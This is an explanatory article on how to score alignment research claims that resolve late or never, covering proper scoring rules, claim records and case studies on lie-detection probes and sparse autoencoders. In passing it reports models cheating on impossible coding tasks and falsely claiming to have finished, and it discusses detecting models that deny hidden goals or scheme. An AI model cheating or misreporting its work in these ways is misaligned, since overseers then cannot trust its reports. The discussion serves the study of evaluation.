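# Scoring alignment research claims that resolve late or never

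## Why some alignment claims cannot be scored when they are made

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of this research produces claims about those systems, such as that a training method makes a model more honest or that a model is fit for release. A *claim* here is any statement in a research paper or safety assessment that is true or false, even if no one ever finds out which. Developers rely most on the *safety verdict*, a claim that a model or method is safe enough for a stated use.

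Professional forecasters have a standard way to measure how reliable their forecasts are. When a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, someone records the forecast and whether it rained. After a few hundred days, the record shows whether rain follows about seven in ten of those forecasts. The same method could work for alignment researchers. Each author would state a probability that their claim is true. This is the author's *report*, and it may differ from what the author privately believes. The *resolution* comes later, when someone settles the claim as true, false or void by a rule fixed in advance. A formula then turns the report and outcome into a *loss*, a number assigned to the report, where lower is better.

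Many alignment claims cannot be scored when they are made because they concern models that nobody has built yet or motives that nobody knows how to observe.

### A claim that a benchmark can settle

Some alignment claims are nearly as easy to score as weather forecasts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellows program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten known failures in language models. These included deception and sycophancy, which means caving in to a user's mistaken belief. Public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases with a scoring method, already measure all ten.

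Each agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, and had about 30 minutes on one processor to apply it to a small model. A separate evaluator then worked out, for each benchmark, what share of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If the untrained model answers honestly in 60% of test cases and the trained one in 80%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. That mean drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not score well by improving on only one. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and it kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. On that hidden benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the untrained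 model for all ten failures.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best automated method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. These are ordinary disputes about a measurement, though, and researchers can tell whether a method improved the score on the hidden benchmark as soon as the evaluator finishes.

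A benchmark score may not settle an alignment claim. Chen and colleagues describe their benchmarks as proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures have no benchmark because they first appear in the strongest models, or were too minor in weaker ones for anyone to build a test. Others may appear only when an agent works on a task for days.

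### Work that nobody can grade reliably

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that a popular plan for alignment research could end in disaster even if no AI agent tries to sabotage it. Under this plan, agents take over more and more of the research until they produce most of the evidence that the next, stronger model is safe.

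Bowkis and colleagues first distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task lacks them, though people may still judge it well, just as they can easily recognise a picture of a bus without being able to define what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is also systematically wrong, which the paper calls hard-to-supervise. It uses "overall safety assessment" to mean an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), which is a report in the vocabulary above. Bowkis and colleagues find that two hard-to-supervise tasks are central to any such assessment.

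One such task is judging how far results from proxies carry over to the real danger. Researchers rely on proxies because nobody can safely put a possibly dangerous model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. The other task is adding up evidence whose errors are correlated. Suppose ten papers each support the verdict "safe", and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be close to 20%. A combined estimate that treats the errors as independent can therefore be far too confident, even if every paper states its own uncertainty correctly.

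Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing usually corrects such errors in science. But they argue that alignment researchers can't safely rely on it, because an overoptimistic assessment may lead a developer to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

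They expect AI-written research to make this worse, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no human would think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. As evidence that current models produce flawed work, they cite developers' own figures. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Somebody caught those errors. They concede that many errors of this sort are still fairly easy to catch, but they don't estimate how many go uncaught, and it is hard to see how they could. So the claim that automated research will contain more hidden errors than human research remains a prediction. The claim that feedback is missing is better supported, and the problem affects human authors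 just as much.

### An example: the 95% lie detector

Suppose three authors publish a claim that their probe will catch at least 95% of deliberate lies told by next-generation models. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, to estimate whether it is lying.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts and then tested them on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been given that goal in training, so its denial was a lie and the other's was honest, but a reader could not tell them apart from the visible text. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

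In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier lie-detection probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many failed to flag the characters' false statements. All eight also failed at least one of three tests of whether they relied on misleading cues, such as whether the model was obeying instructions. A simple new probe, trained on data that separated truth from obedience, did better.

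The claim that a probe "catches 95%" of lies is also incomplete unless it states a limit on false alarms, since a probe that flags every sentence catches 100% of lies. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements caught 56.8% of cases when its threshold allowed 2% false alarms, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. The same probe scored 0.979 on AUROC, a common summary measure on which 1 is perfect.

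Researchers also define "lie" differently. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that the model believes to be false. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts what the model says in its default role as a helpful assistant, even if it is role-playing a flat-earther. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider it unclear whether such role-play is strategic deception. Two careful teams could therefore run the three authors' probe on the same transcripts and disagree about whether it reached 95%.

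### Late, conditional, refutable, unresolvable

Claims like this one go unscored for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Four kinds are worth separating.

A *late* claim has a definite answer that nobody can get yet. Suppose the three authors name a test set, a false-alarm limit and the developer whose next model they mean. Their claim can then be scored by running the test when the model arrives. Whether Chen and colleagues' improvements survive extensive further training is also a late claim, and anyone with enough computing power could settle it.

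A *conditional* claim is about what would happen if some condition were met. An example is the claim that a probe would still catch 95% of lies if a developer trained a model to evade it. If no developer ever does so, the claim can never be scored. Safety verdicts are often implicitly conditional, since a verdict of "unsafe to release" tends to prevent the release that would have tested it.

Some claims are *refutable but not confirmable*. One proven lie would refute the claim "This model will never lie to its developers about its goals", but a year without one would not confirm it, because lies may have gone unnoticed. Such claims therefore need a different way of scoring.

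A claim is *never resolvable* when nobody can name an observation that would settle it. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model certainly misleads Alice, but it may be trying to give her a false belief or only carrying out a trained reflex. Deciding which requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues think this is difficult at best and possibly underdetermined, meaning that the evidence may never favour one account over the other. Researchers can then only ask other people for their judgement, and those people may all share the same error. "Never" refers to present methods, and better tools for reading a model's internals could turn some of these claims into ones that resolve late.

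The lie-detector claim can fall into any of the four categories, depending on its wording. If it covers only a fixed test set, it resolves late. If it covers every lie a model tells in everyday use, it is much harder to confirm, because unnoticed lies are not counted. If "deliberate" refers to a motive, the claim may be unresolvable.

### Proper scoring rules

Once an outcome arrives, the scorer needs a formula. The obvious choice, a loss equal to the distance between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), gives authors an incentive to exaggerate. An author who believes a claim with probability 0.7 expects a loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 from reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 from reporting 1.

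A *proper scoring rule* is one under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Brier's answer was to square the distance. Writing q for the report and y for the outcome, the Brier loss is

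(q − y)²

The main alternative, the logarithmic loss, is −ln q if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false. Both scoring rules are strictly proper.

| Report q | Brier loss, claim true | Brier loss, claim false | Log loss, claim true | Log loss, claim false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

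Because the Brier score squares the error, an author minimizes their expected loss by reporting their true belief. If they believe a claim with probability p and report q, the expected loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. With a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, and exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.25.

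The Brier loss never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic loss is infinite if an author gives a probability of zero to something that then happens. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) show this with solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had an infinite average logarithmic loss but a lower Brier loss than those from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193). The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the logarithmic rule makes such a slip "an unforgivable sin". The Brier loss is the safer default for alignment researchers because they may have only a handful of resolved claims in a career, and one infinite loss would outweigh all their other results. One could argue, though, that declaring a catastrophe impossible ought to be close to unforgivable. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also uses the Brier loss, as part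 of the reward that trains language models to state how confident they are.

### Charging more for a false "safe"

The Brier loss treats the two directions of error alike. A report of 0.9 on a false claim costs 0.81, and so does a report of 0.1 on a true one. For safety verdicts this looks wrong. A mistaken "unsafe" may delay a useful product, whereas a mistaken "safe" may put a dangerous model into the world. The natural repair is to multiply the loss by some number c, say 5, whenever the claim turns out false:

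- claim true: (1 − q)²
- claim false: c × q²

The catch is that this rule is no longer proper. The expected loss is now p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)c q². Setting its derivative to zero gives the report that minimises it:

q = p / (p + c(1 − p))

If one of the three authors believes the lie-detector claim with probability 0.9 and c = 5, that author's best report is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. Honestly reporting 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.41, while reporting 0.64 reduces it to 0.32. A belief of 0.5 becomes a report of 0.17. The penalty divides the reported odds by c, so 9 to 1 becomes 1.8 to 1.

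A reader who knows c can reverse the distortion by multiplying the odds back up, but only if every author shades by exactly the right amount. If an author ignored the incentive and honestly wrote 0.9, the reader would adjust it to 0.98, which is a bad error to introduce into a safety assessment.

The same problem arises with any proper scoring rule, not only squared losses. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) sets out a general result due to Gneiting and Ranjan. If a proper rule is multiplied by a weight that varies with the outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true belief multiplied by that weight and rescaled. Scoring people only after disasters is the extreme case. In a simulation in the paper, a forecaster who always guessed far too high had an average error of 2.51, against 0.64 for an ideal forecaster. But when only the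 largest 5% of outcomes were counted, the bad forecaster had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35. An institution that reviews its safety verdicts only when a model has caused harm would likewise reward always predicting trouble.

One solution is to report the probability honestly and apply the caution only when deciding whether to accept the claim. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives the standard rule: if wrongly accepting a claim is five times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, accept only when the odds in its favour exceed 5 to 1, a probability of about 0.83. An honest report of 0.9 exceeds this threshold, but the shaded 0.64 does not, so a developer who applied the threshold to shaded reports would be counting the same danger twice.

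A scoring rule can also carry the extra weight and stay proper if the weight attaches to a level of confidence. As Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, practically every proper rule is a weighted mix of simple threshold penalties, each of which applies when a report is above the threshold and the claim is false, or below it and the claim is true. The Brier loss weights all thresholds equally, but a scorer can add weight to the high ones. Suppose a scorer adds to the Brier loss a penalty of 1 if the report is above 0.83 and the claim is false, and of 0.2 if the report is below 0.83 and the claim is true. A false claim reported at 0.9 then receives a loss of 1.81, more than double the plain Brier loss of 0.81. Yet an author who believes the claim has a 0.9 probability of being true still expects a smaller loss from reporting 0.9 (0.19) than from reporting 0.64 (0.34). *Minimal Superior Penalties*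 (2026) proves the related result that a fixed penalty for a wrong decision can be added to any strictly proper rule without making it improper.

Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared a wide variety of proper scoring rules on forecasts of world events and found that the conclusions varied greatly from one rule to another. The three authors therefore need to agree with their scorer on the rule, including any threshold and added penalty, before the next models exist, so that nobody can choose a rule afterwards to make a particular person look good.

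## Recording a claim and scoring it when later evidence arrives

The three people who made the lie-detector claim now have a formula, but they can't apply it while the wording of their claim is open to dispute. They need a claim record, which is a dated document that a stranger could use to settle the claim. They should deposit it somewhere that keeps every version, so that nobody can change it unnoticed.

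Claims are hard to score later if nobody recorded how to judge them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast said that about 232 million Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, but researchers who later checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which covered only people aged 15 and older. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities. Even for the most prominent studies, Muehlhauser found no sign that the forecasters had ever checked their results.

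### Writing the claim record

The record has seven entries. Here is how the three authors might fill them in, in order.

| Entry | What the authors write |
|---|---|
| Wording | "We will retrain our probe, using the attached recipe, on the first flagship language model that Developer A releases after 1 January 2027. On test set T it will flag at least 950 of 1,000 lies and at most 30 of 1,000 honest answers." |
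| Report | 0.8, stated jointly on 1 December 2026 |
| Date | Test within 90 days of the release; final deadline 31 December 2028 |
| Evidence that counts | One run of test set T, which an outside laboratory keeps sealed. A "lie" is a denial by a copy of the model that testers have trained to pursue a hidden goal. An "honest answer" is the same denial by a copy without that goal. |
| Who decides | Three named outsiders by majority vote, with two named substitutes |
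| Checkpoints | Every six months the authors state a new dated report; the old ones stay |
| When the claim is void | Developer A releases no such model by the deadline, refuses access to its internal activity before testing starts, or the testers cannot instil the hidden goal |

The claim is worded as a count because a count leaves nothing to argue over. A probe that catches 94% of lies in the long run would still, by luck, flag 950 or more out of 1,000 lies about one time in ten. The authors can allow for that luck in their report, so the judges don't have to consider it.

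The definition of a lie follows the test that Hollinsworth and colleagues ran, which makes the claim much narrower than the original. A probe that detects denials of a hidden goal might still miss a model's lie about whether it had run a piece of code. Scoring the claim requires this narrowing, but researchers can cover more ground by registering several claims, one for each kind of lie they care about.

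A source of evidence may also disappear before the deadline. On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast future events and receive scores, administrators try to replace a defunct or inadequate source with an equivalent one, unless the question rules that out. The three authors could name a second laboratory now.

Researchers should not judge their own claims. Metaculus's question-writing guidelines forbid questions that let their own author decide the outcome. For its most important questions, the site appoints a "resolution council", a person or group named in the question, and may replace a member who is unavailable.

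The last entry, which defines when a claim is void, needs the most care. Metaculus calls an outcome ambiguous when nobody can tell what happened. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but a key assumption of the question failed, or when the condition of a conditional question never occurs. None of these outcomes produces a score, so an author may be tempted to steer a losing claim towards "void". Suppose the three authors believe their claim with probability 0.8 but expect half of all failures to end as void, because the developer will withdraw access once early results look bad. Only the scored cases count, so they would do best to report 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. The void entry therefore covers only a refusal that comes before testing starts, and the authors should add that a later withdrawal counts as a failure.

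### How often questions fail

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8% of Metaculus questions have been annulled. The team built a system of AI agents that wrote and then resolved 1,499 questions about events in the last months of 2025. A human forecaster checked 100 of them at random and judged that three should be annulled, from which the team estimates a rate of about 4%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 8%, so the system's apparent advantage over Metaculus may be due to chance.

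The expected data source had failed in all three cases, once because a US government shutdown stopped the data collection. The automated judges caught only one of the three, and they annulled just five of the 1,499 questions overall. Bosse and colleagues trace this to the main model's tendency to accept search snippets without checking whether the question allowed that source. AI agents used to settle alignment claims are likely to produce an answer where a careful person would say there isn't one.

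Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has a record closer to what a research group might produce. Its staff attach predictions to grants, such as a 70% chance that a charity will reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022) reports in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that 1,345 of these had come due by March 2022. Staff had marked 743 (55%) as true or false and 115 as "Not Assessed", and 487 were overdue for scoring. Many of the overdue predictions belonged to active grants, which staff review at renewal, so most of the gap in scoring reflects delay rather than ambiguity. But Prieto warns that the unscored predictions may differ from the scored ones, and that the person who made a prediction usually also scored it and might lean towards a flattering reading.

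Alignment claims will probably end up without a clear answer more often than questions about the next three months of news. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that a longer horizon gives the world more time to change in ways that make a question hard to resolve.

### Scoring the old report

Retroactive scoring uses today's evidence to score a report as it stood when it was made. Suppose Developer A releases its model in January 2028 and the probe flags 910 of the 1,000 lies. The claim is false, and the report of 0.8 from December 2026 receives a Brier loss of 0.64. If the authors had lowered their report to 0.4 at a checkpoint in 2027, that report would receive a loss of 0.16. The 2027 report would not replace the 2026 one, because readers who relied on the claim in 2026 relied on 0.8.

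Hindsight can bias judges, who may find a result obvious once they know it. One safeguard is to show them the claim's wording and the evidence but hide the authors' names and the report until they have ruled. Hindsight can also affect authors, who have an incentive to call the wording unclear if their claim scores badly. Metaculus requires stronger evidence for such a complaint if nobody raised the problem while the question was open.

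Most published alignment claims have no record and no stated probability. Some researchers have proposed inferring a probability from words such as "likely", but Muehlhauser wanted to see more validation before relying on this method. Without a probability, a judge can still say whether an old claim was true. But if the judge makes up a probability after learning the outcome, the score doesn't measure a forecast that anyone made.

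### Partial and reversed evidence

Some evidence changes how likely a claim is without settling it. Suppose Developer A refuses access to its flagship model but lets the laboratory test a smaller one, and the probe catches 80% of that model's lies. The record above would make the claim void. It could instead allow the judges to settle the claim at a probability, as *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends for ambiguous outcomes in prediction markets. If the judges put the probability that the claim is true at r, the loss is a weighted average of the two possible losses:

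r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q²

The judges can use Bayes' rule to find r. They multiply the odds on the claim before the new evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose they start from even odds and think a result this poor is three times as likely if the claim is false. The odds become 1 to 3, so r is 0.25. The report of 0.8 then receives 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.49, compared with 0.64 for an outright refutation.

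Under this rule, an author does best by reporting the value of r that they expect the judges to choose. This value matches the author's own belief only if they expect the judges to be right on average. If the judges are known to be pessimistic, authors will adjust their reports to match. Settling a claim by what later forecasters believe gives authors the same incentive. The starting odds should come from the record or the judges, never from the author's report, because otherwise a confident author would partly confirm their own claim.

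Refutations can also turn out to be wrong. Metaculus re-settles questions when it finds that an earlier decision was mistaken, and some of its questions plan for a quick first answer and a later correction. Suppose the laboratory discovers in 2029 that it had swapped some labels and that the probe really flagged 960 lies, with false alarms still under the limit. The claim is now true, the loss falls from 0.64 to 0.04, and anyone who counted the higher loss against the authors should correct it. If the laboratory instead finds only that it ran the test on the wrong model, nobody knows how the probe would have done on the right one. The scorer should then cancel the loss and reopen the claim, because throwing out the refutation doesn't confirm the claim. In both cases, the old entry should stay visible with a note beside it, and the record should set a last date for appeals.

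### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022 Burns and colleagues published a method for finding out what a language model "knows" without relying on what it says. Their contrast-consistent search takes a statement and its negation, such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green", and records the model's internal activity on each. It then trains a small probe that turns each recording into a probability. Nobody tells the probe which statements are true. Its training only minimises

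(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities for the statement and its negation. The first term is zero when they add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The hope was that few features of a model other than its knowledge would fit this pattern.

In a companion post about the paper's place in alignment research, the lead author wrote that the method could classify statements as true or false with surprisingly high accuracy and no human labels. The author added that the paper had not shown how to separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say, or how to catch a model that was actively deceiving people. The author still predicted that a refined version could help find the beliefs of superhuman models. According to *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, people often "got a bit carried away" with the results.

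In 2023 Farquhar, Varma and colleagues challenged the method's rationale by proving that, for any way of sorting statements into two groups, some probe achieves zero loss. For example, a probe can output 1 for a statement and 0 for its negation when the statement mentions a company, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't. Each pair of outputs is fully confident and adds up to one, so the loss is zero even though the outputs don't depend on whether the statement is true.

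The proof doesn't show that the simple probes used in practice would go wrong in this way, so the team also ran experiments. They added the word "banana" to half of the pairs and "shed" to the rest, and the probes often detected the added word instead of the truth. In another experiment, they inserted a character, Alice, who gives wrong answers about companies because of her anti-capitalist views. About half of the probes learned Alice's opinion, according to the talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*.

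Farquhar and colleagues published probabilities for their claims, which is rare. They were more than 95% confident that contrast-consistent search was unlikely to be directly helpful for putting alignment strategies into practice, and 70% confident that unsupervised consistency methods in general would not be directly helpful either. They also listed findings that would change their minds, such as a demonstration that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from that of characters it simulates. Nobody can score these probabilities yet, because the post gives no date for resolving them and doesn't define "directly helpful".

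Later results have mostly gone against the original method, contrast-consistent search. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared it with a newer method that also needs no human labels. The original scored 67%, 63% and 53% on three benchmarks, and the newer one scored 77%, 91% and 68%. The 53% is only three points above the lowest possible score, because the probe can't tell which of its two answers means "true" and the researchers counted whichever reading scored higher, which is always at least 50%. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also found that the method does not work reliably on every dataset, and tried to improve it.

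A fair scorer would split the history into separate claims. Burns and colleagues' claim that a probe can beat chance without labels was true, though the method is unreliable. The evidence weighs heavily against the claim that such a probe finds knowledge specifically, rather than whatever feature stands out most. The prediction about superhuman models remains open, and scoring it as failed would penalise Burns and colleagues for their readers' enthusiasm. The success of the newer method slightly favours unsupervised approaches.

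### Sparse autoencoders

The second case is about sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers across the field hoped that each entry, or latent, would match a concept a person could understand. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave its two main goals as scaling these autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

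The same team reported negative results in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with hard problems, such as detecting deceptive models, they should already make something new possible. The team chose to test them on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) that the detector had not seen in training. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to generalise well because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns.

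An ordinary linear probe on the model's raw activity was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks, and probes on the autoencoders' latents did not match it. A probe on a single latent couldn't even fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents fitted them and passed a test on similar data, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The autoencoders did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, though the team thought it could plausibly have found this another way.

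The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders, and its explanation is a good example of how to treat evidence that changes a claim's probability without settling it. No single negative result was a strong reason to change course, but other projects on probing, making models forget things and steering their behaviour had produced similar results. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to be a "gamechanger" any time soon and plausibly never would be, but it did not call them useless.

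Four such results should move a judge further if they are independent. A judge who starts at even odds that sparse autoencoders will transform the field, and thinks each negative result is twice as likely if they won't, should drop to 33% after one result and to 6% after four independent ones. But these four are not fully independent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the other probing study, shares two authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, with the DeepMind one. If all four results came from a single fixable flaw in current autoencoders, they would count for little more than one, and the judge should stay near 33%.

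*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added to the doubts. Autoencoders with one half frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones in a probing test that used five latents. Research continues, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether autoencoders that perform well also find reproducible features. The narrow claim that probes on latents would beat ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests failed in this test. The broad hope can't be scored, because nobody fixed a date or said what would count as a game-changer.

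### What a penalty in ten years is worth today

Both cases took a year or more to produce serious counter-evidence, and some safety claims will take ten years. Most people care less about a penalty the later it comes. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a forecaster in the top 1% of a platform who admitted this about a question on whether the US government would sue certain technology companies. A "yes" might earn points soon, but a "no" could only come years later, when the forecaster would probably not care.

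If an author discounts the future at a yearly rate d, a loss due in t years feels like the loss divided by (1 + d)ᵗ. When every outcome arrives on the same date, this shrinks all the losses equally, so honest reporting still gives the lowest expected loss. But the author also weighs that smaller loss against immediate rewards, such as the extra attention a confident paper may attract.

Suppose raising the reported probability from 0 to 1 brings an author immediate benefits worth 0.1 in Brier loss. An author who believes the claim with probability p does best by reporting p + 0.05 × (1 + d)ᵗ. The table shows the effect when the loss comes after ten years.

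| Yearly discount rate | How large a loss of 0.81 feels today | Best report for an author who believes 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.91 |

A funder can hold back part of the reward until the claim resolves. Suppose it offers 100 for a safety assessment, pays 60 now, and pays 40 × (1 − Brier loss) at resolution. An author who reported 0.9 then gets 39.60 if the claim is true and 7.60 if it is false. The funder doesn't have to collect a fine from someone who may have changed careers. But to an author who discounts at 10% a year, 40 paid in ten years is worth about 15.40 today. If the funder adds 4% annual interest, the 40 grows to 59.20, which is worth about 22.80 today. Only interest at the author's own discount rate would restore the full 40.

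Prediction markets also give traders little reason to bet on questions that resolve late. A trader who thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents expects to gain 10 cents whether it pays out tomorrow or in five years, and over five years the money could earn more elsewhere. The two largest platforms have tried to fix this by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began in 2024 and Polymarket in 2025, too recently for long-running markets to show the effect.

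In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) simulated markets with language models as traders, giving them the same information whether a market ran for four days or two years. The longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, whereas earlier theory suggested about 6 and a study of real markets found 4.7 to 10.9. Paying interest on traders' positions removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. It also raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the four-day markets.

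Maresca concludes that interest works mainly by attracting participants. That is encouraging for held-back rewards, since authors might otherwise refuse such contracts. But language models tend to trade more rationally than people, and some safety claims take much longer than two years to resolve.

### When bad news comes early

Delay causes a worse problem when one answer can arrive sooner than the other. The claim "nobody will break this safeguard before 2037" can turn out false next year, but nobody can confirm it until 2037. An impatient author gives more weight to a loss that comes early than to one that comes late.

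Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that this breaks every strictly proper scoring rule if the scorer applies it as soon as the answer is known. Their simplest example is a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. She can win the series in the second game or the third, but she can only lose it in the third. Let p be the forecaster's true probability that she wins the series, e the probability that she does so in the second game, and r the extra weight on a result that comes one game earlier. With the Brier loss, the forecaster's best report is

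(p + e × r) / (1 + e × r)

If the players are evenly matched, p is 0.75 and e is 0.5. An extra weight of 10% then raises the best report to 0.76.

For the safeguard claim, discounting distorts the report in the other direction, towards predicting a break. Suppose the author believes the claim with probability 0.8 and expects any break to come after one year. At a discount rate of 10%, a loss after one year feels 2.36 times as large as the same loss after ten. This has the same effect as multiplying the penalty for a false "safe" by 2.36, which lowers the author's best report from 0.8 to 0.63.

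Hoga and Lehmann also looked for the effect in real forecasts. They compared the forecasts of 202 active Metaculus forecasters on 775 questions with a fixed date and 798 about events that could happen early. For events that happen 30% of the time, the average forecaster reported 32.9% when the date was fixed and 36.4% when the event could come early. For events that happen 70% of the time, the early-event forecasts averaged 79%. The gap remained after adjusting for topic and when comparing forecasts by the same person. Half of the forecasts were for less than four months ahead, so Hoga and Lehmann expect larger distortions over years.

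The data can't show that impatience is the cause, because people may instead expect change to come too soon. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low on a limited set of questions asking whether something will *not* happen, and that a mere bias would be unlikely to produce this result. The result rules out a general tendency to say "yes", but a tendency to expect change would produce the same pattern.

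Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies. A scorer could increase later rewards to offset the discounting, but would need to know each forecaster's discount rate. Correcting the reports afterwards requires knowing exactly how forecasters distort them. Dropping rewards gives up the reason for scoring, and reputation would still matter. They prefer the fourth remedy, which is to fix a date and wait until then. In a claim record, the judges could announce a refutation at once, since other people may need to know, and apply the loss only on the final date. The reputations of the people who made the claim would still suffer early.

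### Scoring the checkpoints

A record with checkpoints produces several reports for one claim, and averaging them carelessly can reward dishonesty even in perfectly patient authors. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in the scoring rule of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier loss over the days a question was open and multiplied it by the share of those days on which the forecaster had an active forecast. If a question closed early, the calculation used the shortened period. A forecast from the first two weeks therefore made up the whole score if the event happened at the end of the second week, but only 2/52 of it if the question ran all year.

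Take an event with a 10% chance of happening at the end of week two, and no chance after that. A forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and zero for the rest of the year. The expected loss is

0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

and it is lowest at q = 0.74. The forecaster believes 10% and does best by reporting 74%, which cuts the expected loss from 0.081 to 0.026. The distortion grows as the early window shrinks. With a belief of 1% and a window of one day in two years, the formula gives 88%. (The paper prints 99.86%, but that comes from entering 1% as 1.)

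Dividing by the question's planned length, even when it closes early, fixes this. Both terms above then carry the factor 2/52, and the best report is 10% again. Metaculus already scores this way, although forecasters then earn fewer points when a question resolves early, which confuses new users. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew of the flaw and used a proper rule on its in-house platform. For the lie-detector claim, which has four planned checkpoints, the scorer should add the losses for the checkpoints that took place and divide by four, even if the answer arrives after the second.

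### Retroactive prizes

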